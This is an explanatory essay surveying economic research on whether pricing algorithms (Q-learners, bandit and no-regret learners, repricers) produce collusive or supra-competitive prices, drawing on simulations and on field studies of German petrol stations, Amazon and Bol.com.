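
Slow learning is less of an obstacle to collusion in markets where a round takes a fraction of a second. The Decoder's *AI trading bots can independently learn to coordinate for higher profits* describes simulations of financial trading by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in which learning algorithms developed two kinds of collusive behaviour. Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions could take place in such markets within days or even hours, but they warn that their model doesn't apply directly to financial markets, where sellers usually have less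 power over prices.

### Training before launch

A firm could avoid most of the delay by training its algorithm in a simulated market, where a session takes only a few seconds of computing time. But the algorithm will compete against a different rival when it goes live.

Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners that had also been trained. The profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the algorithms had learned worked only with their old partners. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level.

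This only partly answers the objection, since a tenth of 850,000 rounds is still far more than 165. Den Boer and colleagues add that a firm can't learn from simulations what its customers will pay. It could estimate demand from past sales, but any error in the estimate would carry over into training.

### Identical software, started together

In the original simulations, both sellers start together with the same algorithm, learning rate and list of prices. The researchers also filled in the sellers' initial tables using the market's profit formula, which the sellers aren't supposed to know. The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* says that this much synchronisation "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement".

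Some of these assumptions matter less than others. In 2022 den Boer and colleagues themselves expected the results to hold if each firm chose its own learning rate within reasonable limits, but they were less sure about different starting times. In the original study, the profit gain also stayed above 70% with several other ways of filling in the initial tables.

Real sellers rarely change their prices at exactly the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore had two Q-learners take turns setting prices. Each price stays fixed for two rounds, and the seller with the lower price gets all the customers. Each algorithm bases its price only on its rival's current price, so with seven allowed prices its Q-table has just 49 entries.

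After 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached a collusive equilibrium, 241 of them at the monopoly price. In these 241 runs, when one seller was forced to cut its price, a price war followed in which that seller lost more than it had gained from the cut. Prices then returned to the monopoly level.

With 25 allowed prices, almost no runs ended in equilibrium. The sellers undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply, and then the undercutting began again. The same seller always made the costly jump, while its rival benefited. Average profits were still above the competitive benchmark.

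Klein's results show that pricing algorithms can learn to collude without setting prices simultaneously or remembering their own past prices. Both sellers still used the same algorithm and began learning together, so the results don't show whether collusion depends on those conditions.

### A simple alternative earns more

If firms choose their software independently, a colluding algorithm also has to do well against rivals that use different algorithms. Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a well-known bandit learner. Exp3 scores each price using its own past profits and charges higher-scoring prices more often.

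The table shows a seller's discounted profit from the first round onward, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. The discount factor is 0.9999, which corresponds to daily price changes and an annual interest rate of 3.7%.

| Seller's algorithm | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A seller earns more with Exp3, whatever its rival uses. But if both switch to it, each earns 0.37 instead of 0.49, so the choice of software is itself a prisoner's dilemma. With a discount factor of 0.95, the choice makes almost no difference.

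Exp3's win over the Q-learner is a good reason not to put an untrained Q-learner into a live market, but it is little evidence about trained ones. The test covers about 84,500 rounds, and at the end the Q-learner still chooses its price at random 71% of the time, so Exp3 was mostly beating a rival that hadn't finished experimenting. A fairer test of collusion would pit Exp3 against an algorithm that had already learned to punish price cuts.

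### Trained algorithms and human sellers

People can also collude without communicating, so high prices among algorithms are a new problem only if people would have charged less. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compares algorithms with people in the same market. Sellers choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers buy from the cheapest seller, each paying up to 4. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4.

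The algorithms trained against each other beforehand. The human participants played three games with different partners, and each game had a 5% chance of ending after every round. The study reports average market prices.

| Sellers | Two-seller market | Three-seller market |
|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Algorithms | 3.97 | 2.26 |

In two-seller markets, the algorithms were clearly better than people at keeping prices high. In three-seller markets, they beat only inexperienced people, and by the third game there was no significant difference. Klein notes that the algorithms in the turn-taking market did no better than people had done in an earlier experiment.

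Werner then let people compete against an algorithm that no longer learned. It used a version of win-stay, lose-shift, charging 4 if all sellers had charged 4 in the previous round or all had charged 1, and charging 1 in nearly all other cases. In a two-seller market, each seller earns 120 per round at the monopoly price of 4. A person who cuts to 3 earns 180 in that round, but the algorithm charges 1 in the next round, when the person can earn at most 30. The person therefore earns at most 210 over the two rounds, compared with 240 from keeping the price at 4.

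Markets with one person and one algorithm had an average price of 2.61, not significantly different from the 2.48 for two people. The algorithm could therefore sustain high prices about as well as a human partner, even with rivals it had never encountered. This is the best available evidence against the claim that collusion requires identical software. In three-seller markets, adding one algorithm seemed to increase competition. The average price was 1.32 with one algorithm and 1.86 with none, though the evidence for a difference was weak (*p* = 0.07). With two algorithms and one person, the price was 2.48.

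However, Werner chose the algorithm from 10 million simulations for each market size by looking for strategies that were profitable, hard to exploit and able to recover from a price war. Over the full range of learning settings, 53% of algorithms in three-seller markets learned to charge the competitive price. The training market was also identical to the real one, with fixed and known demand. A firm with a poor estimate of demand might not get the same results.

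Den Boer and colleagues argue that a convincing demonstration of learned collusion should include random demand that the firms don't know in advance. It should also measure profit from the start, let the sellers begin at different times, and test the algorithm against reasonable competitors.

They believe that software could meet these conditions, and two of them have worked on algorithms designed to do so. Such software would probably need one component for colluding, another for competing, and a third to work out which suits the current rival. They advise competition authorities to learn to recognise these components in a firm's code.

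## High prices without threats or punishment

Software that can't punish a rival may still end up charging the monopoly price, because it can misjudge how customers respond to its own price. In the opening example with two sellers, each sells

quantity = 10 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price).

Suppose a seller doesn't know this formula and estimates demand from its own past prices and sales, ignoring its rival. If both sellers have always charged the same price, the data fit the line quantity = 10 − price perfectly. The most profitable price on that line is 5, the monopoly price. The seller could earn 28.1 instead of 25 by cutting its price to 3.75 while its rival stays at 5. But the estimated line predicts a profit of only 23.4, so the seller would expect the cut to reduce its profit.

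If the sellers experiment independently, the rival's price only adds noise to the data. Each seller correctly estimates that it loses two sales when it raises its price by 1, and both end up at the competitive price of 3.33, even though they still ignore each other. More generally, if the two prices vary equally and have a correlation of *c*, the estimated loss is 2 − *c* sales, and prices settle at 10/(3 − *c*). A correlation of 0.5 gives a price of 4. A negative correlation gives a price below the competitive level, so ignoring a rival doesn't always help sellers.

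### How prices come to move together

*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) studies two sellers that keep re-estimating demand this way. According to a summary in the online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2020), the outcome depends on what the sellers already know.

If each seller knows how strongly its own price affects sales and estimates only the overall level of demand, prices converge to the competitive price. They converge to the monopoly price if each seller instead knows the level of demand and estimates only the effect of its own price. In the example, when both sellers charge 4, each sells 6 units. A seller that knows the level of demand is 10 attributes all four missing sales to its own price, estimates that it loses one sale per unit of price, and raises its price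 to 5. If sellers have to estimate both numbers, prices can settle above, at or below the competitive price, depending on where they start.

This does not show which outcome is likely. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) analysed sellers that first charge independent random prices for a while and then always charge the price they estimate to be best.

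Suppose both sellers test prices close to 2. Each correctly estimates that it loses two sales for each unit it adds to its price, and moves to 3. Because both have moved, each one's sales fall from 8 to 7, rather than to the 6 it would have sold by moving alone. If the early tests were small, this shared move accounts for most of the price variation in the data. Each seller then estimates that it loses only one sale per unit, so both keep raising their prices towards 5.

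Baek and colleagues prove that when both sellers start with the same average price, prices reach the monopoly level if that starting price is below the competitive level or above the monopoly level. If it is between the two levels, prices stay there. These exact results assume very small experiments and a very long period of pricing afterwards. Prices also rose above the competitive benchmark in simulations based on demand estimates for rental housing in Greater Boston. But those simulations assumed that actual rents were competitive, so they can't show that software raised those rents.

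Continued experimentation can prevent the problem. Baek and colleagues contrast their result with two other 2026 papers, by Light and Wang and by Yang and co-authors, in which sellers never stop making independent random changes. Without some other link between the sellers, prices in those models converge to the competitive level.

### Experiments that match by accident

Some algorithms skip the demand curve and compare the profits from different prices directly. One is a bandit learner called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In round *t*, it gives each price the score

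average profit so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times it has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest score, so it returns to a neglected price from time to time.

Suppose the two sellers can charge only 5 or 3.75. The table shows a seller's profit.

| | Rival charges 5 | Rival charges 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 5 | 25 | 18.75 |
| Seller charges 3.75 | 28.1 | 23.4 |

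Charging 3.75 earns more whatever the rival does. But if both sellers use UCB and demand has no random variation, they will both charge 5 almost all the time. Each tries both prices in the first two rounds, after which they have identical data, so the same formula gives them the same price in every later round. They only observe profits of 25 when both charge 5 and 23.4 when both charge 3.75, which makes 5 look better.

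Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) prove this result in the main text of *Algorithmic Collusion* and then add noise. Their simulated market has 91 possible prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. Each seller sees only its own profit. The researchers ran 500 simulations of two million rounds at each noise level.

| | High noise | Medium noise | Low noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median price with UCB | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
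| Runs in which the two prices were within one cent | 3% | 25% | 69% |
| Profit with UCB, as a share of the best possible against the rival's prices | 95% | 89% | 81% |
| Median price with random experiments | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Noise keeps prices down because it gives the two sellers different data, so their experiments stop matching. The bottom row shows a simpler algorithm that tries a random price 1% of the time and otherwise charges the price with the highest average profit. Its prices stayed close to the competitive price at every noise level.

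These high prices appear to be a mistake, because with little noise, each seller gives up about a fifth of the profit it could earn against its rival's prices.

Two companies' software seems unlikely to synchronise exactly, but a repricer that follows a fixed rule can produce the same correlation. When one seller used UCB and the other instantly matched its price, the median price was between 0.65 and 0.80 at every noise level. This case may be more realistic, because matching a rival's price is an ordinary pricing rule.

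Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in prices for 830 popular Amazon products from 2014 and 2015. They used variation in the number of new reviews as a stand-in for noise in demand. For products with the least variation, the top two sellers' prices tended to be more closely correlated, and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the theory, but they didn't observe the sellers' algorithms or costs, so shared wholesale costs could also explain the correlation.

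### Coupled learning

Random experiments don't always prevent high prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a mechanism called "spontaneous coupling", which can link algorithms that experiment randomly and independently.

Suppose two Q-learners with no memory of past prices play the game in the profit table. While both charge 5, each occasionally tries 3.75 and earns 28.1. The estimated profit from 3.75 gradually overtakes the estimate for 5, and one seller switches. The other soon follows, and both now earn 23.4. Each algorithm updates its estimate for 3.75 in almost every round, so that estimate falls quickly. The estimate for 5 stays near 25 because the algorithm rarely tries that price, and both sellers go back to charging 5. The same process kept bids low in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulated first-price auctions.

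Banchio and Mantegazza analyse this in a game where two players each have $2 and can invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money always pays a player more, but both do better if both invest. In a simplified version where the players start with the same estimates, cooperation can persist if the share of random experiments is below

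1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*).

This limit is about 67% when *g* is 1.8 and just under 10% when *g* is 1.1, so preventing cooperation takes more experimentation when the players gain more from it.

The cycle occurs because the algorithm updates some estimates faster than others. If it updates them all at the same speed, the cycle disappears. This may explain why the random experimenters in the previous table priced competitively. They averaged all past profits for each price, so the estimate for a frequently used price didn't change faster than the others.

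An algorithm that knows the rival's price and how customers choose can also update all its estimates after each round, much as Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders did when they could see the winning bid.

### A $23 million book about flies

In the most extreme case, the software doesn't learn or estimate anything. In 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon, where the two new copies cost over a million dollars each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen worked out the sellers' rules by watching the page. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

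Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a price of $135 passes $23 million in 51 days. The Register (2011) reported a peak price of $23,698,655.93. The day after the peak, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

Both rules probably made sense to their owners, but neither had a sensible upper limit. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, which would explain the markup.

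Used copies started at $35.54, so no customer had to pay these prices, and the sellers were mainly hurting themselves. The price was far above any plausible monopoly price. A price above the competitive level is therefore poor evidence on its own that software has found a profitable strategy, let alone a collusive one.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Economists disagree about how many of the simulated high prices are mistakes of this kind. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that Q-learners could settle on high prices even when they had no memory or were set to maximize only the current round's profit, and punishment can't work in either case.

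In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call high prices without threats or punishment "spurious" collusion, while "genuine" collusion relies on punishment. They trace much of the difference to how the algorithms experiment.

The researchers simulated two sellers of the same product, which cost each seller 1 and for which customers would pay up to 2. In one version, every price started with an unrealistically high profit estimate. The algorithm charged the price with the highest estimate, lowered that estimate when the actual profit fell short, and moved on to another price. This guarantees some experimentation early on but none later, so a low price that earned nothing because the rival was even cheaper may never be tried again. In the other version, the algorithms started with neutral estimates and sometimes chose prices at random, doing so less often over time.

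Without memory, the first version's prices settled well above cost, while the second's almost always settled at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. When the algorithms could remember the last round's prices, the first version still charged high prices even if it put almost no weight on future profits. The second charged high prices only when it put enough weight on future profits, and it punished price cuts.

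This is good evidence that the original 2020 results weren't just a failure to experiment, but other questions about them remain. Epivent and Lambin found that the same algorithms also punish a rival for raising its price, which seems an odd thing for a cartel to do. Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still genuine collusion, since a grim trigger strategy would also punish a price increase, but they admit the behavior is puzzling. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, argue that researchers are far from settling whether learning algorithms collude, and warn that high prices may come from limits on training time or data.

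A firm has good reason to correct software that misses profits, but a mistake may last a long time if nobody notices it. In the opening example, the seller's demand estimate fits all its data, so the seller would discover the error only if it cut its price while its rival didn't.

### High prices from a random pricer

Arguably, high prices require neither a threat nor a mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers with no costs, where the one with the lower price gets every customer and the highest possible price is 1. The competitive price is close to 0.

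One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much per round as the best single price would have earned. The other draws its price each round from a fixed distribution and never reacts to anything.

If the random seller is equally likely to charge any price from 0 to 1, the learning algorithm makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* when it charges *p*. Its average profit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5, so it learns to charge 0.5. It then earns 0.25 per round on average, the random seller earns 0.125, and customers pay 0.375.

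The random seller can earn much more by setting its price above *p* with probability 0.37/*p*, for every *p* between 0.37 and 1. The learning algorithm then earns about 0.37 at any price in that range, and a slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price near 1 the algorithm's best choice. Both sellers earn about 0.37 per round, so customers pay about 0.74.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that, with a suitable learning algorithm, neither seller could gain much by switching to any other software. They conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without threats.

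Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this isn't collusion, because collusion requires both sellers to be complicit and only one is behaving non-competitively. The learning algorithm does what any good pricing algorithm should do when demand is stable.

Hartline seems right about the word. The random seller could earn almost 1 in a single round by charging just under its rival's price, but if it did this every time, the learning algorithm would start to undercut it. Its random prices sacrifice immediate profit to keep the rival's price high, which looks more like manipulation than competition. But customers still pay 0.74. Hartline notes that a regulator may struggle to tell such a seller from one that just prices badly, and concludes that both would need regulating to keep prices competitive.

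### Why the type of regret matters

The no-regret guarantee above concerns "external regret", which is a fairly weak test when two sellers' prices move together.

Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one customer per round, and the customer buys from the cheaper one or picks at random if the prices are equal. In each round, both sellers charge the same price, which is $8 in an eighth of rounds, $4 in another eighth, $2 in a quarter and $1 in half. The average price is $2.50, so each seller earns an average of $1.25 per round.

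Neither seller would have done better with a single fixed price. A seller charging $7.99 throughout would have won the customer only in the rounds when the rival charged $8, for an average profit of about $1. Charging $3.99, $1.99 or $0.99 would also have earned about $1. The sellers therefore have no external regret, although they charge far more than the competitive price of about a cent.

By a stricter measure, a seller has "swap regret" if it would have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. Here, a seller that replaced $8 with $7.99 would have won every customer in those rounds instead of half, nearly doubling its profit from those rounds. The same applies to the other prices, so both sellers have a lot of swap regret.

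*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that two algorithms with no external regret can sustain high prices in markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. If both meet the stronger guarantee of no swap regret, each can earn at most about one price step per unit. High prices can survive in a two-seller market if only one algorithm has the stronger guarantee and its rival has the weaker one. In larger markets, two algorithms with the stronger guarantee are enough to bring prices down. Even with the weaker guarantee, the highest possible profits shrink exponentially as the number of sellers grows, and they were negligible beyond five sellers in numerical tests.

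The first result shows only that such a pair of algorithms exists. Many common algorithms with no external regret favour the prices with the best past averages. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two such algorithms will converge to competitive prices in the same kind of market.

### A tournament of standard algorithms

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, provide the broadest test of which outcomes are typical. As a benchmark for their language-model experiments, they paired seven standard algorithms in every combination, including each against itself, and ran each of the 28 pairings ten times for ten million rounds. The sellers offered identical products, and the cheaper one got every customer.

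In 25 pairings, prices ended in the competitive range. The table shows the exceptions, with prices scaled so that 0 is cost and 1 is the highest allowed price.

| Pairing | Final price |
|---|---|
| UCB against itself | 0.93 |
| PPO against weighted fictitious play | 0.46 |
| UCB against PPO | 0.25 |

PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts its pricing to increase total profit over time. Weighted fictitious play charges the most profitable price against a weighted record of the rival's past prices. PPO reached competitive prices in five of its seven pairings, so aiming for long-run profit doesn't by itself lead to high prices.

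UCB's result against itself fits the earlier explanation, because its regret guarantee requires each price to have a stable average profit, which isn't the case when a rival is also learning. Against five of the six other algorithms, UCB ended at competitive prices.

The tournament suggests that high prices are the exception among standard algorithms, at least when firms choose different ones. But all-or-nothing competition gives sellers an unusually strong reason to undercut each other, whereas in most markets a slightly more expensive seller keeps some of its customers.

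The algorithms could also take a long time to reach competitive prices. When both algorithms in a pair used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned, they reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds. When neither did, they typically needed about 600,000 rounds, or 14 months at one price per minute. Customers could overpay throughout that period, even if the algorithms eventually compete.

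### Does harm require intent?

Customers in the opening example pay 5 instead of 3.33 whether the sellers fear punishment or have misread demand. Sellers can therefore harm customers without using a punishment strategy or intending to raise prices above the competitive level.

Intent may matter a great deal for liability. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that US courts have interpreted the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, as requiring an express agreement. Two firms that independently install software that ignores rivals haven't made one. Yet ignoring rivals can be profitable for both, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified". A firm that ignores its rivals on purpose could have the same code as one that does so to keep its model simple. This is one reason some researchers would judge algorithms by their swap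 regret instead of their owners' intentions.

A ban on punishment strategies would leave these mistakes in place, and enforcing it by hiding rivals' prices from pricing software could make them worse. Without those prices, the software would be less able to punish a price cut, but it would also lack the information it needs to separate the effect of a rival's price on sales from the effect of its own.

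## Prices after firms adopted pricing software

Researchers who study real markets rarely know which firms use pricing software. Clark and Ershov point out that the firms that adopt it may differ from other firms in ways the data don't record. Even if the software clearly raises profit margins, it may do so for reasons other than weaker competition.

Suppose a petrol station with no local rival sells 10 − *p* units at price *p* and has no costs. Its manager charges 4 and earns 24. Software that estimates demand correctly would charge 5 and earn 25. Adopting it would therefore raise the price by a quarter without any collusion.

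Differences between adopters and other firms can bias a comparison in either direction. If the best-managed stations buy the software first, it will seem to have caused margin increases that would have happened anyway. If stations buy it because a new competitor is hurting them, it will look less profitable than it is.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). Since 2013, German gas stations have had to report price changes to a public authority in real time, so the researchers could follow prices at every station in the country. They could not see which stations used pricing software.

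They therefore inferred adoption from the sudden changes in pricing behaviour described earlier, which about a fifth of stations showed. They looked at how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. For each measure, a statistical test picked the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. Some stations probably counted as adopters by coincidence, but chance wouldn't explain why most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software went on sale.

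Stations that adopted the software differed from those that didn't, so the researchers used an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but affects margins in no other way. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters might subsidise the software, as brands had done with electronic payment, and that decision shouldn't depend on whether a particular station has a good manager.

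| Stations compared | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | About +15% |
| Adopters with no local rival | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, only some adopted | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, all adopted | Almost +40% |

These are the published results. In a 2020 draft, Assad and co-authors had reported 9% on average and 28% for markets with two stations.

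The instrument would be invalid if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as the whole brand's pricing policy. But such a change should also have raised margins at stations without local rivals. As a further check, a 2021 draft of the study used local broadband quality as the instrument, because most pricing software runs in the cloud. The resulting estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

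Better forecasting also doesn't fit the table well, since it should help even a station that has no rivals or is the only one in its market to adopt. The software seems to have changed how stations compete. Once every station in a market had adopted, a station was no more likely to follow a rival's price increase, but it was more likely to follow a cut immediately, which leaves the rival little to gain from cutting.

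It is much less clear whether the software learned to do this. In the 2021 draft, margins started to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. That delay would fit algorithms that slowly learn to punish price cuts, but it would also fit owners gradually changing the software's settings. Vendors advertise machine learning, but the researchers did not observe the software or whether rival stations used the same product. A shared vendor could coordinate its customers' prices. Plaintiffs allege this about rental software and, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026), about petrol stations in California. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the German brands or their software suppliers.

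Changes other than pricing software can move margins at least as much. In the 2021 draft, the increase for two-station markets was 3.2 cents a litre. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that a reform of German petrol pricing on 1 April 2026 raised petrol margins by 5–6 cents, though the effect was strongest at the start and diesel margins did not change significantly.

The result may also depend on owners leaving the software alone, as most petrol stations reportedly do. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to use a collusive algorithm. When using it meant delegating fully, prices were higher at first but fell in later games as people undercut the algorithm, which discouraged others from adopting it. The paper suggests treating these findings as a lower bound on the risk, because firms that expect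 such software to be profitable would adopt it more often.

### How fast reactions raise prices

Pricing software can weaken price competition even if no seller punishes rivals for cutting their prices. Brown and MacKay (2023) argue in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that it's enough for one seller to react faster than another, or to commit to a pricing rule that depends on its rival's price.

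In the opening example with two sellers, where the competitive price is 3.33, suppose one seller sets its price once a week and the other can respond within minutes. The fast seller always charges its most profitable price, which is (10 + *r*)/4 when the slow seller charges *r*. The slow seller's sales are 10 − 2*r* plus the fast seller's price. It knows how its rival will respond, so it expects to sell

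10 − 2*r* + (10 + *r*)/4 = 12.5 − 1.75*r*.

The slow seller's profit is highest when its price, *r*, is about 3.57, and the fast seller then charges 3.39. Both prices are above the competitive level. The slow seller earns 22.3 and the fast seller 23.0, up from 22.2 each before. The slow seller has less reason to cut its price because it knows the fast seller will follow.

A fixed rule can have a much larger effect. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives the example of a retailer whose software always undercuts a rival by $3. Suppose one seller's software in the two-seller market always charges 0.5 less than its rival. The rival can't win customers by undercutting it, so the rival's most profitable price is 4.75, and the software charges 4.25. If the software matched the rival's price instead, the rival would charge 5, the monopoly price.

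These rules work only if the owner doesn't keep changing them. When the rival charges 4.75, the undercutting seller would earn more in the short run by charging 3.69 than 4.25. But if it switched to 3.69, the rival would stop expecting it to follow the rule. Software makes the commitment to a rule believable because firms change their prices much more often than they change the program.

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday morning. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the two fastest retailers made 13% and 34% more price changes to the same product over the next 72 hours than over the same period in weeks when the weekly retailer could have changed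 its price but didn't.

The faster retailers were also cheaper. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. This fits the theory, but speed may not explain the whole gap, since the slow seller in the example is only about 5% more expensive. A retailer with lower costs might have both better software and lower prices, and people who buy from a pharmacy's website may care less about price than people who buy elsewhere.

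In the October 2021 version of the paper, Brown and MacKay fitted a model to these prices and compared it with a market where all firms set prices at the same time. In the model, differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumer surplus by 4%. The figures don't come from comparing the market before and after firms adopted the software. The model produces these effects even if the software doesn't learn.

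The theory provides another explanation for the German results, but it fits them only partly. A difference in pricing speed should raise margins when only one of two stations adopts the software, but the German study found no such increase. The German data don't show whether the cause was collusion or a commitment to pricing rules by both stations, and Brown and MacKay conclude that it could be either.

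### Repricers on Amazon

On Amazon, researchers know more about the pricing rules. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studied sellers before and after they switched on a repricer. The sellers cut their prices by 16.9%, and market prices fell by 9.7%. The fall took about two months, according to estimates for about 27,000 offers, each of which is one seller's listing of one product.

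| Days after switching on | Seller's own price | Buy Box price | Share of time in the Buy Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7% | No change | +6 points |
| 15 | −12% | −4% | +11 points |
| 60 | −15% | −9% | +9 points |

At first, the repricer mostly lowered an expensive seller's price to the existing market price, so the seller won the Buy Box more often without other sellers having to change their prices. The market price fell later. Prices had been almost flat before the switch, so sellers don't seem to have adopted the software in response to a price war, but they could have adopted it when they decided to compete harder.

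It isn't clear that the sellers benefited. For 4,035 offers with data on sales and costs, sales and profits appeared to fall after the switch. But Musolff warns that the sellers of these offers were unusual, and their prices fell much less than average.

Two repricers that keep undercutting each other will push the price down to whatever minimum their owners have set. To avoid this, vendors developed "resetting" rules, which raise the price again when it gets too low or at regular intervals.

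Suppose two sellers pay $10 a unit for the same product, and customers buy 24 − *p* units from the cheaper seller, where *p* is that seller's price in dollars. Each seller uses a pricing program that undercuts the other by $1. The first program has a floor of $14 and returns to $20 whenever its next price would reach that floor. The second keeps undercutting down to $10.

1. The first seller charges $20, and the second undercuts it at $19.
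2. They take turns undercutting each other, at $18, $17, $16 and $15.
3. The first seller's next price would be $14, so its software raises the price to $20.
4. The second seller's software still aims to be $1 cheaper, so it raises its price from $15 to $19, and the cycle starts again.

The monopoly price in this market is $17, which is also the average price as prices fall from $19 to $15. More generally, the average price in Musolff's model equals the monopoly price as long as profit falls off equally on either side of it. The seller that resets the price loses sales each time, so it prefers a long cycle, but it doesn't want prices to drift too far from the most profitable level.

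Over one cycle, the first seller earns $96 and the second earns $184. The first earns less because it sells nothing while it waits at $20, but two undercutting programs with floors at cost would eventually earn nothing. Neither rule includes a punishment for price cuts. The second seller may have bought software only to be the cheapest, and that instruction now leads it to raise its price after its rival does.

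Sellers lose the fewest sales if they raise their prices back up when few people are shopping. In a typical daily cycle on Amazon, the price jumped between 2 and 5 a.m. Chicago time. One pricing program, Informed, offered a "Smart Price Reset" that raised prices during the period with the fewest past sales "in order to help drive prices up". Another, SellerSnap, had a "Yo-Yo" rule that could raise the price to its maximum for 20 minutes every three hours.

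In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%, according to *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. The resetting seller's highest price rose by about 13% immediately. Competitors' highest prices had barely moved after 30 days, but were up about 3% after 60 days and 8% after 90. Rising wholesale costs could explain some of the increase, but they wouldn't easily explain why the resetting seller raised its price so long before its competitors did.

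When Musolff included crowded markets, the effect on competitors was weaker and less clear. One possible reason is that, in the model, two other sellers who are both undercutting keep following each other's low prices, so neither raises its price when the resetting seller does.

A 9.7% fall followed by an 11.4% rise would leave prices about 1% above where they started. The two estimates come from different sets of products, so this calculation doesn't measure the total effect. Still, the 11.4% rise alone doesn't show that customers pay more than they did before sellers used repricers. Price cycles were still relatively rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricer. Musolff's model predicts that cycles could become much more common and prices could rise a lot if the available software stays the same.

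Most of this software did not learn. Musolff found in the settings pages of popular repricers that all offered undercutting and most offered resetting. The seller chose the amounts and limits. SellerSnap advertised an "AI Repricer", but its strategies seemed to amount to undercutting or matching. Bramante (2024), in *Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, tested commercial repricers in a field experiment and also found them less sophisticated than expected, though some of their behaviour looked collusive under certain conditions.

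Musolff notes that two repricers that match each other's prices may quickly reach the monopoly price and stay there. Unlike a price cycle, that steady price would look the same as a competitive one to a researcher without reliable data on margins.

### When more sellers help

Pricing software can also lower prices where a seller has no competitors. *Algorithms in the Marketplace* (Wieting and Sapi, 2021) studied about 2,800 popular products over more than two months on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. Buy Box prices were especially high when two algorithmic sellers competed and the number of sellers was moderate. When there were many sellers, the algorithms competed fiercely and lowered the price.

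Algorithms also lowered prices for products with only one seller. Wieting and Sapi suggest that managers with thousands of products can't adjust each price by hand, and that software corrects some of the prices they set too high. This is the same kind of correction as in the petrol station example above, but here it benefits customers.

The high prices with two algorithms are consistent with collusion, but resetting or matching rules would also produce them. Sellers may also choose to automate products that already have high margins. The study does not establish that the software learned.

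### Amazon as a follower

A 2026 working paper by Eunsun Kim studies Amazon's own prices rather than those of its independent sellers. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Amazon Can Shape Prices by Responding to Rivals*, Kim recorded prices for 216 products at major American retailers about every two hours from November 2024 to June 2025. In over 91% of the periods when a product's price changed, only one retailer changed it, so Kim could usually see which retailer moved first.

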